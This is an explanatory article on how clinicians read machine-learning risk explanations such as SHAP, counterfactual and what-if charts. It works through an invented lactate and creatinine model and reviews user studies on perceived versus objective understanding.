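# How interactive visualisations affect clinicians' understanding of machine-learning risk explanations

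## Clinical risk models and the charts that explain them

A clinical risk model is a program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a clinical event, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or death on the ward. The inputs, such as age, latest heart rate and lactate level, are called features. Hospital software may raise an alert when the estimated probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

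Some risk models are simple enough to calculate by hand. Many others combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the program, so developers add a chart to each estimate showing which features contributed to it. Some charts are static, while others let clinicians change a lab value and see how the predicted risk changes. Experiments can test whether this interactivity helps clinicians understand the model, but understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of what the charts contain.

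Clinical risk models can use dozens or thousands of features. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a model that estimates how likely a ward patient is to die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 features (demographics, laboratory results and vital signs, followed over the hospital stay) and was trained on data from 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, which uses 3,905 features to estimate the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low in the next five minutes of an operation.

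### Why a clinician might want a reason

In an example chart from Lundberg and colleagues, Prescience puts a patient's odds of low blood oxygen at 2.4 times the usual. The chart breaks this figure into factors that multiply to 2.4: 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else. An anaesthetist who saw only the total would know the risk was raised but not how to respond. The breakdown shows a low tidal volume, which the anaesthetist may be able to correct, and a high body mass index, which can't be changed that day. In *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models*, Van Belle and Van Calster (2015) make a related point about breast cancer, where two patients with the same risk estimate can need different treatment because only one has a tumour that responds to hormones.

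The reasons behind a score can also expose a fault in the model. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe a risk model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of complications because it did not account for the aggressive care they typically receive. A low score alone would have looked reassuring, but most doctors would question it if a chart showed asthma among the features that lowered the risk.

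Clinicians do not always want explanations. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software allocates a bed than when it helps diagnose a pneumonia that resembles another lung disease. Two interviewees said junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and nearly all treated an explanation as a prompt to go and review the patient.

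Evidence that reasons improve clinical judgement is scarcer than evidence that clinicians like them. Lundberg and colleagues had five anaesthetists use recorded operations to predict low blood oxygen in the next five minutes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their accuracy rose from 0.66 without the Prescience model to 0.78 with it. The model alone reached 0.81. The anaesthetists received the score and the reasons together, so the study can't show how much the reasons contributed.

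### Three families of explanation

An attribution divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline among the features, as in "Raised lactate accounts for more of this patient's risk than raised creatinine." A counterfactual is an altered version of the patient's data for which the model would give a different result, as in "With a lactate of 3 instead of 4, this patient would not have triggered the alert." A rule lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction, as in "If lactate is at least 3.5 and creatinine is at least 2, the model raises an alert."

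Explanations of real models are more complicated. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the counterfactual changes four of a patient's features at once, lowering heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen delivery and raising blood pressure. The rule for the same patient has four conditions, each tied to a time in the stay. The first is a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission. The rule is also hedged, since changes to other features are only *unlikely* to bring the patient out of the high-risk group while the conditions hold.

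Brown and colleagues showed all three kinds of explanation to 39 nurses and physicians, who rated their agreement with statements from −2 to +2. Agreement that they understood the explanation averaged 0.88 for attributions, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. The lead is small, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when the same people rated each kind in general at the end of the survey. The survey had no questions with right answers, so these ratings measure how well clinicians felt they understood. Still, attribution was the favourite, and most standard charts show attributions.

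### A model small enough to check by hand

An invented model with two features is enough to show where the numbers on such charts come from. Let *L* be blood lactate in mmol/L, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and let *C* be blood creatinine in mg/dL, which rises when the kidneys fail. The coefficients have no clinical basis.

$$\text{log-odds of deterioration} = -3 + 0.5(L-1) + 0.8(C-1) + 0.5(L-1)(C-1)$$

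The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% risk, negative values to a lower risk, and positive values to a higher one. The probability for log-odds *z* is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A patient with a lactate of 4 and a creatinine of 2 has log-odds of −3 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 0.8, which is a risk of 69.0%. The baseline patient, with a lactate of 1 and a creatinine of 1, has log-odds of −3, which is a risk of 4.7%. With an alert line at 50%, the three example sentences about lactate and creatinine are all true of this model.

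The last term of the formula is an interaction, so each feature has a larger effect when the other is high. Each extra unit of lactate adds 0.5 to the log-odds when creatinine is 1, and 1.0 when creatinine is 2. It is therefore hard to say how much of the patient's risk is "due to" lactate, because the answer depends on whether creatinine has already risen.

### Sharing out the risk

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an attribution method that deals with this by averaging. It uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to the patient's values one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. It repeats the process for every possible order and takes the mean movement for each feature.

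| Order | Output at each stage (log-odds) | Lactate's step | Creatinine's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then creatinine | −3 → −1.5 → 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Creatinine, then lactate | −3 → −2.2 → 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 2.25 | 1.55 |

Lactate gets 2.25 and creatinine 1.55. Together they make 3.8, exactly the distance from −3 to 0.8. The general formula for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

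Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is a group of features set to the patient's values, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output with the other features at baseline. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders of adding the features in which those in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With two features, it is always one half.

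Lundberg and Lee call the exact sum "local accuracy". They proved that only one way of sharing out a prediction has this property while also giving absent features nothing and never lowering a feature's share when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. A model with 55 features has about 36 quadrillion possible groups of features, too many to calculate one by one, so software estimates the shares by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

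### The baseline and the scale

Every attribution compares the patient with a baseline. In SHAP, the baseline is the model's average output over a background set of patients, which is the best guess for someone whose features are all unknown. The two-feature example uses a single reference patient to keep the arithmetic short. Brown and colleagues used a different attribution method and took the median of 100 patients from the training data as the baseline.

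The choice of reference patient can change which factor appears largest. Suppose the reference patient had a lactate of 2 instead of 1, as might happen if the background set came from an intensive care unit. The same calculation now attributes 1.5 to lactate and 1.8 to creatinine. The patient and the 69.0% risk are unchanged, but creatinine is now the larger factor because a lactate of 4 is less unusual among intensive care patients.

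Clinicians think in percentages, but many of these charts use log-odds. In a model that adds up its features on the log-odds scale, a given rise in lactate changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the patient's starting risk, unless lactate interacts with another feature. The change in percentage points does depend on the starting risk, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 100% while log-odds have no limits. A rise of 1.5 in log-odds takes a patient from 4.7% to 18.2%, a gain of 13.5 points, but takes a patient at 50% to 81.8%, a gain of nearly 32.

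Developers can still calculate shares in percentage points. For the invented patient, lactate adds 36.3 points and creatinine adds 28.0, which together raise the risk from 4.7% to 69.0%. Padmanabhan and colleagues teach the method this way, using an average risk of 10% and a patient at 15%. Age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1. Prescience's chart instead adds log-odds, which is the same as multiplying odds. On that scale, lactate's share of 2.25 multiplies the invented patient's odds by about 9.5, and creatinine's 1.55 multiplies them by about 4.7. A clinician who does not know which scale a chart uses can easily mistake a bar of 2.25 for 2.25 percentage points.

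### Four ways to draw the same numbers

A waterfall plot shows the features in rows, with the smallest contributions at the bottom. According to the notebook for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts from the baseline output at the bottom, and each row moves the value right in red or left in blue until it reaches the patient's prediction. For the invented patient, a red creatinine bar would run from −3 to −1.45, and above it a red lactate bar from −1.45 to 0.8. The intermediate value of −1.45 results from the averaging and is not the model's prediction for any patient. It corresponds to a risk of 19.0%, while the model predicts 10.0% for a patient with raised creatinine and normal lactate. The axis is in log-odds by default for XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees. When a model has more than ten features, the plot merges the least important into one row.

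A force plot lays the same pieces end to end in one horizontal strip. Features that raise the risk extend from the left, features that lower it extend from the right, and the two sides meet at the patient's prediction. The invented patient has no features that lower the risk, so the strip would be two red blocks, 2.25 and 1.55 units long, running from −3 to 0.8. The SHAP software can relabel the axis in probabilities without moving the blocks. The ends would then be labelled 4.7% and 69.0%, but the middle of the strip would be 25%, not 37%, the average of the two ends. Prescience used an early version of this layout, in purple and green. Lundberg and colleagues also turned the strip on its side and placed strips for successive moments next to each other, so that an anaesthetist could see a falling tidal volume raise the risk during an operation.

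The bar chart is plainer, with one bar per feature starting from zero, 2.25 for lactate and 1.55 for creatinine. This makes the two easy to compare, but the bars alone show neither the baseline nor the final risk. The notebook for SHAP's *bar plot* also covers a global version that looks similar, but each of its bars averages the sizes of a feature's shares over many patients, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the only other patient in the data were the baseline patient, whose shares are both zero, the global bars would be half as long. According to the 2026 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, 64 studies reported some form of explanation, most often SHAP or a similar method, but most of these explanations were global descriptions of the model's behaviour, not tools for decisions about one patient.

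A heatmap shows many patients without averaging them. In SHAP's heatmap plot, each patient is a column, each feature is a row, and the colour of a cell shows how much that feature contributed to that patient's prediction. A line above the grid traces the model's output. The invented patient would be a single column with two red cells, the lactate cell slightly darker. By default the software puts patients with similar explanations side by side, so a group whose risk comes mainly from lactate would appear as a block of colour. The heatmap suits someone auditing the model better than someone at a bedside, because few people can read an exact value such as 2.25 from a shade of red.

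### Charts from before SHAP

Statisticians were charting risk models for clinicians well before SHAP. The nomogram, a set of printed rulers, lets a doctor find the points for each of a patient's values, add them up and read off the risk. Van Belle and Van Calster replaced the rulers with colour bars, one for each feature, whose shade shows how much each possible value contributes. They also drew patient contribution charts in two versions, one with a separate bar for each feature and one where each bar starts where the previous one ended, much as in a waterfall plot.

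Unlike SHAP, the older charts gave each interaction its own bar. If the lowest lactate and the lowest creatinine in the data were both 1, the invented patient's chart would have bars of 1.5 for lactate, 0.8 for creatinine and 1.5 for the two together. SHAP splits that last bar equally, adding 0.75 to each feature, which gives 2.25 for lactate and 1.55 for creatinine. The older chart is longer, but it shows that the combination matters, which the SHAP chart does not.

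Van Belle and Van Calster also criticised an earlier design by Björk and colleagues, which added features in one fixed order, so a feature's bar depended on its position in that order. They did not test their own charts on clinicians, and wrote that only a user study could show whether such charts make a model easier to understand.

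## What counts as understanding an explanation, and how it is tested

Researchers must define "understanding" before they can measure it in a user study of a risk chart. It can mean reading the chart correctly, knowing how the model behaves, knowing what the chart omits, or judging the patient well. A clinician can do one of these well without doing the others well, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

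### One patient, four kinds of understanding

The invented patient from the previous section has a lactate of 4, a creatinine of 2 and a predicted risk of 69.0%, with an alert line at 50%. The SHAP bars are 2.25 for lactate and 1.55 for creatinine. A nurse who concludes that lactate contributed more than creatinine has read the chart correctly.

Suppose the nurse now wants to know whether the alert would stop if lactate fell from 4 to 3. The lactate bar covers three units above the baseline, so the nurse assigns 0.75 to each unit and subtracts 0.75 from the patient's log-odds of 0.8. That leaves 0.05, a risk of 51.2%, so the nurse predicts that the alert will stay on. The model returns −0.2, a risk of 45.0%, and the alert stops. The nurse read the chart correctly, but the prediction was wrong because, with creatinine at 2, a unit of lactate adds 1.0 to the log-odds, not the 0.75 that the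 averaged bar suggests.

A colleague who has watched the model for months may know that the alert will stop, but still think the chart shows that lactate is the model's most important feature. The chart covers only one prediction, so it doesn't show which feature matters most to the model overall. For a patient with a lactate of 2 and a creatinine of 4, lactate's share is 1.25 and creatinine's is 3.15.

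Understanding the model and its chart is also not enough to decide how to treat the patient. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the lactate of 4 belongs to someone else, and a doctor who understood the software perfectly could still treat a patient who is not deteriorating. Examining the patient might reveal the mistake, even if the doctor ignored the chart.

Clinicians can read a chart without understanding the model behind it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Morais and colleagues on a cervical cancer model. Most of the medical experts in that study found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor influences on a prediction, but they did not find that the charts explained the model.

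### Three questions with right answers

Objective understanding is the share of questions about the model or its explanation that a person answers correctly. The usual test asks people to name the features that matter, predict the output for a new case, and say which change would reverse a prediction. An experiment in Karlsruhe on control and extra information, described later, uses this test. For the invented model, it might run as follows:

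- Which feature contributed more to this patient's risk? (Lactate.)
- Would the model raise an alert for a patient with a lactate of 3 and a creatinine of 1? (No. The log-odds are −2, a risk of 11.9%.)
- How far must the first patient's lactate fall, in whole units, to stop the alert? (One unit.)

Reading a bar chart is enough to tell how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Predicting the model's output for a new case takes some idea of how the features combine, and reversing a prediction means finding a change to the features that works. An attribution chart shows the contributions directly, and a counterfactual shows a change that reverses the prediction, so a study that tested only one of these tasks could favour the explanation that makes that task easy.

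Scores also need to be compared with how well people would do without the chart. Guessing alone gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. Clinical knowledge can also inflate a score, since a nurse who knows that a high lactate is a bad sign will often predict a sensible model's output correctly without any explanation. Questions on which the model departs from medical expectations are a better test of whether someone has learned about the model itself.

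If people can still use an interactive display's controls during the test, they can enter the new patient's values and read off the answer. This shows that they can use the tool, which may be enough on a ward, but not that they could predict the model's behaviour unaided.

### Ratings, trust and reliance

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing whether they did. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, usually measured by their agreement with a statement on a five- or seven-point scale. In the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate, among other things, whether an explanation is understandable and meets their needs. In trust questionnaires, they rate their confidence in the system's competence. All of these measures record opinions, and people can rate a chart highly even when they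 have misread it.

Researchers measure reliance through people's behaviour. They often ask for a person's own judgement, show the model's prediction, and count how often the person switches to it. The total is hard to interpret on its own, because following the model is only desirable when the model is right.

Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 80 right. A doctor who always follows it also gets 80 right. Another doctor follows 72 of the correct predictions and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she relies on the model 76 times instead of 100 but gets 88 patients right. To distinguish the two doctors, a study has to score correct and incorrect predictions separately. Declining to follow the wrong ones is appropriate scepticism, which some of the later experiments measure in clinicians.

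Healthcare studies often test understanding of AI explanations by asking users to rate how well they understand. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working medical AI system. Thirty-three of them measured understanding. Of these, 17 relied on self-report alone, and only two used questionnaires to test users' mental models, meaning their picture of how the system works. The reviewers found this surprising because people often overestimate their understanding. Thirty-one studies measured trust, but only two measured reliance. Samples were often small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods.

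### Reading more into a chart than it contains

A test with right answers can still miss a common mistake if its questions cover only what the chart shows. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) also asked about what the chart leaves out. They recruited 200 adults in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models classified people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

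Each participant saw four explanations. One was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall. Another was a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed. The third was a counterfactual in words, and the fourth was the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation. The researchers used a different disease and a different person for each explanation, so that participants could not carry knowledge from one to the next.

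Each explanation came with two claims, which participants marked as true, false or impossible to infer. One claim was about information stated in the explanation. The other sounded relevant but went beyond that information, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one such claim was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. Participants could not infer this because the bars show how much a feature matters overall, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

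| Explanation | Correct on stated information |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance bars | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

When asked about unstated information, participants scored highest with the counterfactual, at 39%, and significantly lower with the other three explanations. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Participants who wrongly accepted or rejected an unstated claim were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell, and this difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself.

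Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their results only partly support this. Participants read the bar chart and decision surface much better than the equation or tree, yet were not significantly worse at recognising what those charts left out. The safer conclusion is that reading a chart well does little to prevent over-interpretation. Xuan and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people see a feature in the display and assume it must be important. A chart that is easy to read also does little to show what it leaves out. The study used only one unstated claim per explanation, worded differently each time, and its participants were not clinicians.

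In a follow-up study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined how the false inferences arise. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants correctly read the information in each explanation, but then used it to answer questions it could not settle.

| Explanation | What it states | What people wrongly inferred | People, out of 9 |
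|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each feature's share of this prediction | What would happen if the feature increased | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would alter this result | Which features mattered most | 7 |
| Response curve | How this prediction moves as one feature varies | Which features mattered most | 9 |
| Response curve | How this prediction moves as one feature varies | That other people's curves follow the same trend | 9 |

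The invented patient shows why a steep response curve does not identify the feature that mattered most. Creatinine has the steeper curve, adding 2.3 to the log-odds per unit with lactate held at 4, compared with 1.0 per unit for lactate with creatinine held at 2. Lactate still has the larger SHAP share because this patient's lactate is three units above the baseline and the creatinine only one.

One remedy is to show a second chart that supplies the missing information. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, using heart attack risk as an example. If an attribution gives cholesterol the largest share, a reader may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual that combines lower blood pressure with more exercise would show another way to change it.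 Xuan and colleagues did not test the idea on users.

The interviews suggest that a second chart is not enough to correct a misreading. When the nine participants saw all three explanations on one dashboard, many kept using their favourite explanation for every question. One participant had ranked the features from the response curves, then noticed that the attribution chart gave the same ranking and took this as proof that the curves show importance.

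In an online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues found that it helped to explain why a chart did not contain the answer to a question. Some participants received only an attribution chart or a set of response curves with a brief note. Others could also question a chatbot that explained the chart's limits. A third group had a chatbot that explained the limits and then showed a chart that contained the answer. The researchers removed the chatbots before testing participants on new applicants.

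| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | Attribution | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and showed a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups' gain of 37 to 44 percentage points may be partly due to extra time and practice, since they spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Participants' ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly between the groups, so those ratings alone would not have shown the gain.

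### Understanding more, or less, than one believes

People can also underrate themselves. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) built an interface at the University of Waterloo for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The interface shows a risk estimate, the population average and a waterfall chart of the main risk factors. Users can change age, weight and smoking status and see the estimate update. Fifteen people, most with a background in science or technology, explored it using a sample patient's data.

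Participants rated their understanding of eight aspects of the interface from 1 to 5, then answered interview questions about the same aspects, such as whether the risk would rise, fall or stay the same if weight decreased. The researchers scored only the first ten interviews, and one of those lacked ratings, so scores and self-ratings can be compared for nine people. Six of them scored higher than they had rated themselves and three scored lower, one by a wide margin.

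This is weak evidence that people generally underestimate their understanding. The researchers did not test for statistical significance because they had so few participants. The size of the gap also depends on how generously they marked the answers, since a confidence rating of 4 is not equivalent to a mark of 4 for a spoken answer. The study had no static version for comparison, so it can't show whether the adjustable inputs helped. It does show that people with low confidence can still have a fair grasp of a display.

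The interviews also show why trust is a poor measure of understanding. One participant became less confident in the tool because they noticed that changing the smoking setting had no effect on the predicted risk. A study that treated trust as a sign of understanding would have counted this as a failure, even though the participant had learned something about what the model does.

Psychologists have more often found the opposite error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and afterwards their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding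 more for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same illusion with SHAP explanations. They showed people without technical training a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and shaded each cell by the feature's SHAP value. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Chromik and colleagues suggest that people who know which features a model uses, and have seen their effects in a few cases, feel that they know how it reaches every prediction. SHAP may encourage this by giving each feature a single number that includes its interactions with other features, as it does with lactate and creatinine.

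Many clinicians are experts in medicine but know little about machine learning. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied with them without good reason.

The Waterloo result and the illusion can both be real, because the researchers tested different things. Ngai and colleagues mostly asked what was on the screen and what had happened when participants changed an input, which is closer to testing knowledge of facts and procedures. Chromik and colleagues asked how a whole model worked, where the illusion should be strongest. The measures also differed, with the Waterloo study comparing self-ratings with the researchers' marks and the illusion experiments comparing self-ratings before and after an attempt to explain.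 A fall in ratings shows that people judged their understanding to be lower after trying to explain, but it does not measure how much they knew.

Interactive displays may be especially likely to create an illusion of understanding. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A clinician who has become quick with a slider could similarly mistake that skill for an understanding of the model behind it.

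## What a clinician learns by changing a patient's value

A slider is only one way to make a risk chart interactive. On some displays, users can click a bar for more detail but can't change the patient's values. Others have a chatbot that answers typed questions. Researchers call all of these interactive explanations, so a finding about "interactivity" means little unless the reader knows what users could do.

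### Four kinds of interaction

| What the user does | Example with the invented patient | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals or filters detail | Hides every bar shorter than 2, which leaves only lactate | The display |
| Changes the patient's values | Sets lactate to 3, and the risk falls from 69.0% to 45.0% | The model's input and its prediction |
| Changes the settings that generate the explanation | Asks for a counterfactual that leaves lactate alone, and gets a creatinine of 1.6 | The explanation, but not the prediction |
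| Asks a question in words | Types "Why is creatinine on this chart?" | Whatever the answer adds |

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations. It groups the techniques as selective, mutable or dialogic, according to the part each plays in how a person works towards an explanation. Filtering a chart fits the selective group, and questioning a chatbot fits the dialogic one. The mutable group includes both changing the patient's values and changing the explanation's settings, although a user can learn quite different things from the two.

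Bertrand and colleagues found that people considered interactive explanations more useful and performed better with AI when using them, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. Because the overall results combine varied techniques, they are a poor guide to any one of them.

Even sliders can do very different things. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave some of their 64 students in Karlsruhe a slider for each of five features. Each slider controlled how readily the software would alter that feature when it searched for counterfactuals, and the lowest setting ruled the feature out. The sliders did not change the case on the screen. With these sliders, a clinician could tell the software to keep lactate fixed and learn that a creatinine of 1.6 would stop the alert, but could not set lactate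 to 3 and see the new risk. If the students learned little from their sliders, that would not show that a slider for changing a patient's lactate is useless.

Some definitions of interactivity fit tools that let users change the explanation better than tools that let them change the patient's data. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool in which users refine an explanation by adding and withdrawing conditions. It quotes Sokol and Flach, for whom a truly interactive explanation lets users "tweak, tune and personalise" its content. A lactate slider changes the patient's data, and the explanation changes as a result.

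People can also react very differently to different ways of interacting with the same explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock explanations from a model that identifies birds in photographs. One version had a filter for hiding less important details, and another showed where each part of the bird was, or what it was called, when the user pointed at the explanation. A third let people edit the photograph, such as by turning a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Eighteen people liked the pointing feature, and 12 said the filter made explanations less overwhelming. Twelve found the editing overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in broad terms, and six used it to clear up confusion about a static chart.

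Those figures come from interviews. People's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions, and the test covered only which parts of the bird mattered most and least. A study of preferences alone would have favoured the pointing feature, which does not show how the model responds to a change.

"Interactive" can also mean that the user reads several explanations in sequence, as in *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2023), because each explanation covers only one aspect of the model. They tested this on machine-learning experts with a model of acute kidney injury, starting with one explanation and gradually adding others. Their results suggest that the sequence may improve accuracy and confidence, but the extra explanations could produce such a gain without any change to the patient's values.

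Conversation can also supply facts that the chart doesn't show. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reports that free-form conversations about explanations of image models significantly improved comprehension. That result does not apply to a slider, which gives a confused user no explanation of what a bar means.

*Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation study at Yale in which teams of doctors and medical students used a dashboard where they could change a hypothetical patient's lab values or medical history and see how the predicted risk from gastrointestinal bleeding changed. Some teams also had a chatbot. In preliminary results from 55 participants, intention to use such systems rose more with the dashboard alone, while perceived ease of use rose more when the chatbot was added. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and their knowledge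 test covered the management of bleeding, so the study can't show which setup taught people more about the model.

### From a moved slider to a new risk

A what-if control is a slider or input box that changes one of the patient's values and recomputes the predicted risk. Suppose a clinician drags the invented patient's lactate from 4 to 3. The software copies the patient's record, changes lactate to 3 in the copy, and leaves creatinine at 2. It then runs the unchanged model on the copy and displays the new risk of 45.0%. The software needs no access to the model's inner workings, so developers can add a what-if control to any model that takes in a patient's data and returns a risk.

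Changing one value is harder when several features come from the same test. A model might use both the latest lactate and the highest lactate of the past day. If the clinician raises the latest value from 4 to 6 and the software leaves the day's highest at 4, the model receives a record that no patient could have. Developers have to decide which other features should change with the edited value, and the new predicted risk depends on their decision.

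Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Praxa*, reviewed 141 papers on what-if analysis, a term they use both for trying out hypothetical inputs and for finding inputs that produce a desired result. A slider lets a clinician try out inputs, while a counterfactual generator finds inputs that give the desired result. A clinician can also find these by hand, for example by lowering the invented patient's lactate bit by bit until the alert stops at 3.2.

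About 30% of the papers that Gathani and colleagues analysed used what-if analysis to interpret or debug a model, and about 17% used it to assess interventions. A slider on an ordinary risk model suits only the first purpose, because assessing an intervention requires knowledge of cause and effect, which such a model does not provide.

### Every slider position at once

Plotting the risk at each position of the lactate slider gives the patient's response curve, also called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve or a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") profile. The table gives four points on the curve of the invented patient, whose creatinine is 2, and four on the curve of another patient, whose creatinine is 1.

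| Lactate | Risk with creatinine at 2 | Risk with creatinine at 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.0% | 18.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |

The static response curve shows everything the lactate slider can show while creatinine stays at 2. The clinician learns more only by also moving a second slider. Each creatinine value has its own lactate curve, so a printed page would need many curves to match two sliders. A model with 55 features, like the one Brown and colleagues used, has 1,485 pairs of features.

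A partial dependence plot is an average of response curves. To find its height at a lactate of 3, the software sets every patient's lactate to 3, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on each altered record and takes the mean. In symbols,

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\bigl(x_i^{(j=v)}\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the number of patients, $x_i^{(j=v)}$ is the record of patient *i* with feature *j* set to *v*, and *r* is the model's predicted risk. Each term in the sum is one point on one patient's response curve.

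Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend the partial dependence plot over SHAP for showing the general relationship between a feature and predicted risk, but it can mislead someone who applies it to one patient. The last column of the table gives this plot for a ward that contains only the two patients. The plotted risk never rises above 43.6%, so a clinician who read it as describing the invented patient would wrongly conclude that a lactate of 4 does not trigger an alert.

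The average can also hide opposite effects. If a feature raised the predicted risk for half the patients and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the plot would be flat, as though the model ignored the feature. Plotting a curve for each patient would show the difference, as would plotting a separate average for each group, if the developers knew how to divide the patients.

### What the attribution bar leaves out

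A clinician who subtracts the lactate bar from the invented patient's SHAP chart would expect a risk of 19.0% with a normal lactate. But setting the lactate slider to 1 gives a predicted risk of 10.0%. The figures differ because the bar averages lactate's effect over both levels of creatinine, while the slider keeps creatinine at the patient's recorded value of 2.

To see why the bar was wrong, the clinician has to set creatinine to 1 and move the lactate slider a second time. Lowering lactate from 4 to 1 now reduces the risk only from 18.2% to 4.7%. Comparing the two results reveals the interaction between lactate and creatinine, which the single lactate bar could not show.

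Part of this difference comes from the percentage scale, which compresses low risks. Without the invented model's interaction term, the fall in lactate would still lower the predicted risk by 23.2 points with creatinine at 2 and by only 13.5 points with creatinine at 1. Comparing the odds shows whether there is an interaction. In the model without one, the fall in lactate divides the odds by about 4.5 at both creatinine levels. In the full model, it divides them by about 20 when creatinine is 2 and by about 4.5 when creatinine is 1. A clinician who sees only percentages can notice that the two drops in risk differ, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from an interaction.

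### An early clinical example

Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) introduced Prospector, an early what-if tool for medical data, in *Interacting with Predictions*. They evaluated it in a case study with data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from electronic medical records. The study did not examine clinicians using such models at the bedside.

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a display that gives each feature a horizontal bar, with a circle at the patient's current value. Users can drag the circle and see the prediction change in real time. The colour at each point on the bar shows the risk the model would predict for that value, so users can see where a change would matter before they make it. If the software can identify impossible values, it greys them out and the circle snaps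 back to the last possible value. When users sort the features by how much a change would affect the prediction, a white circle marks a suggested new value.

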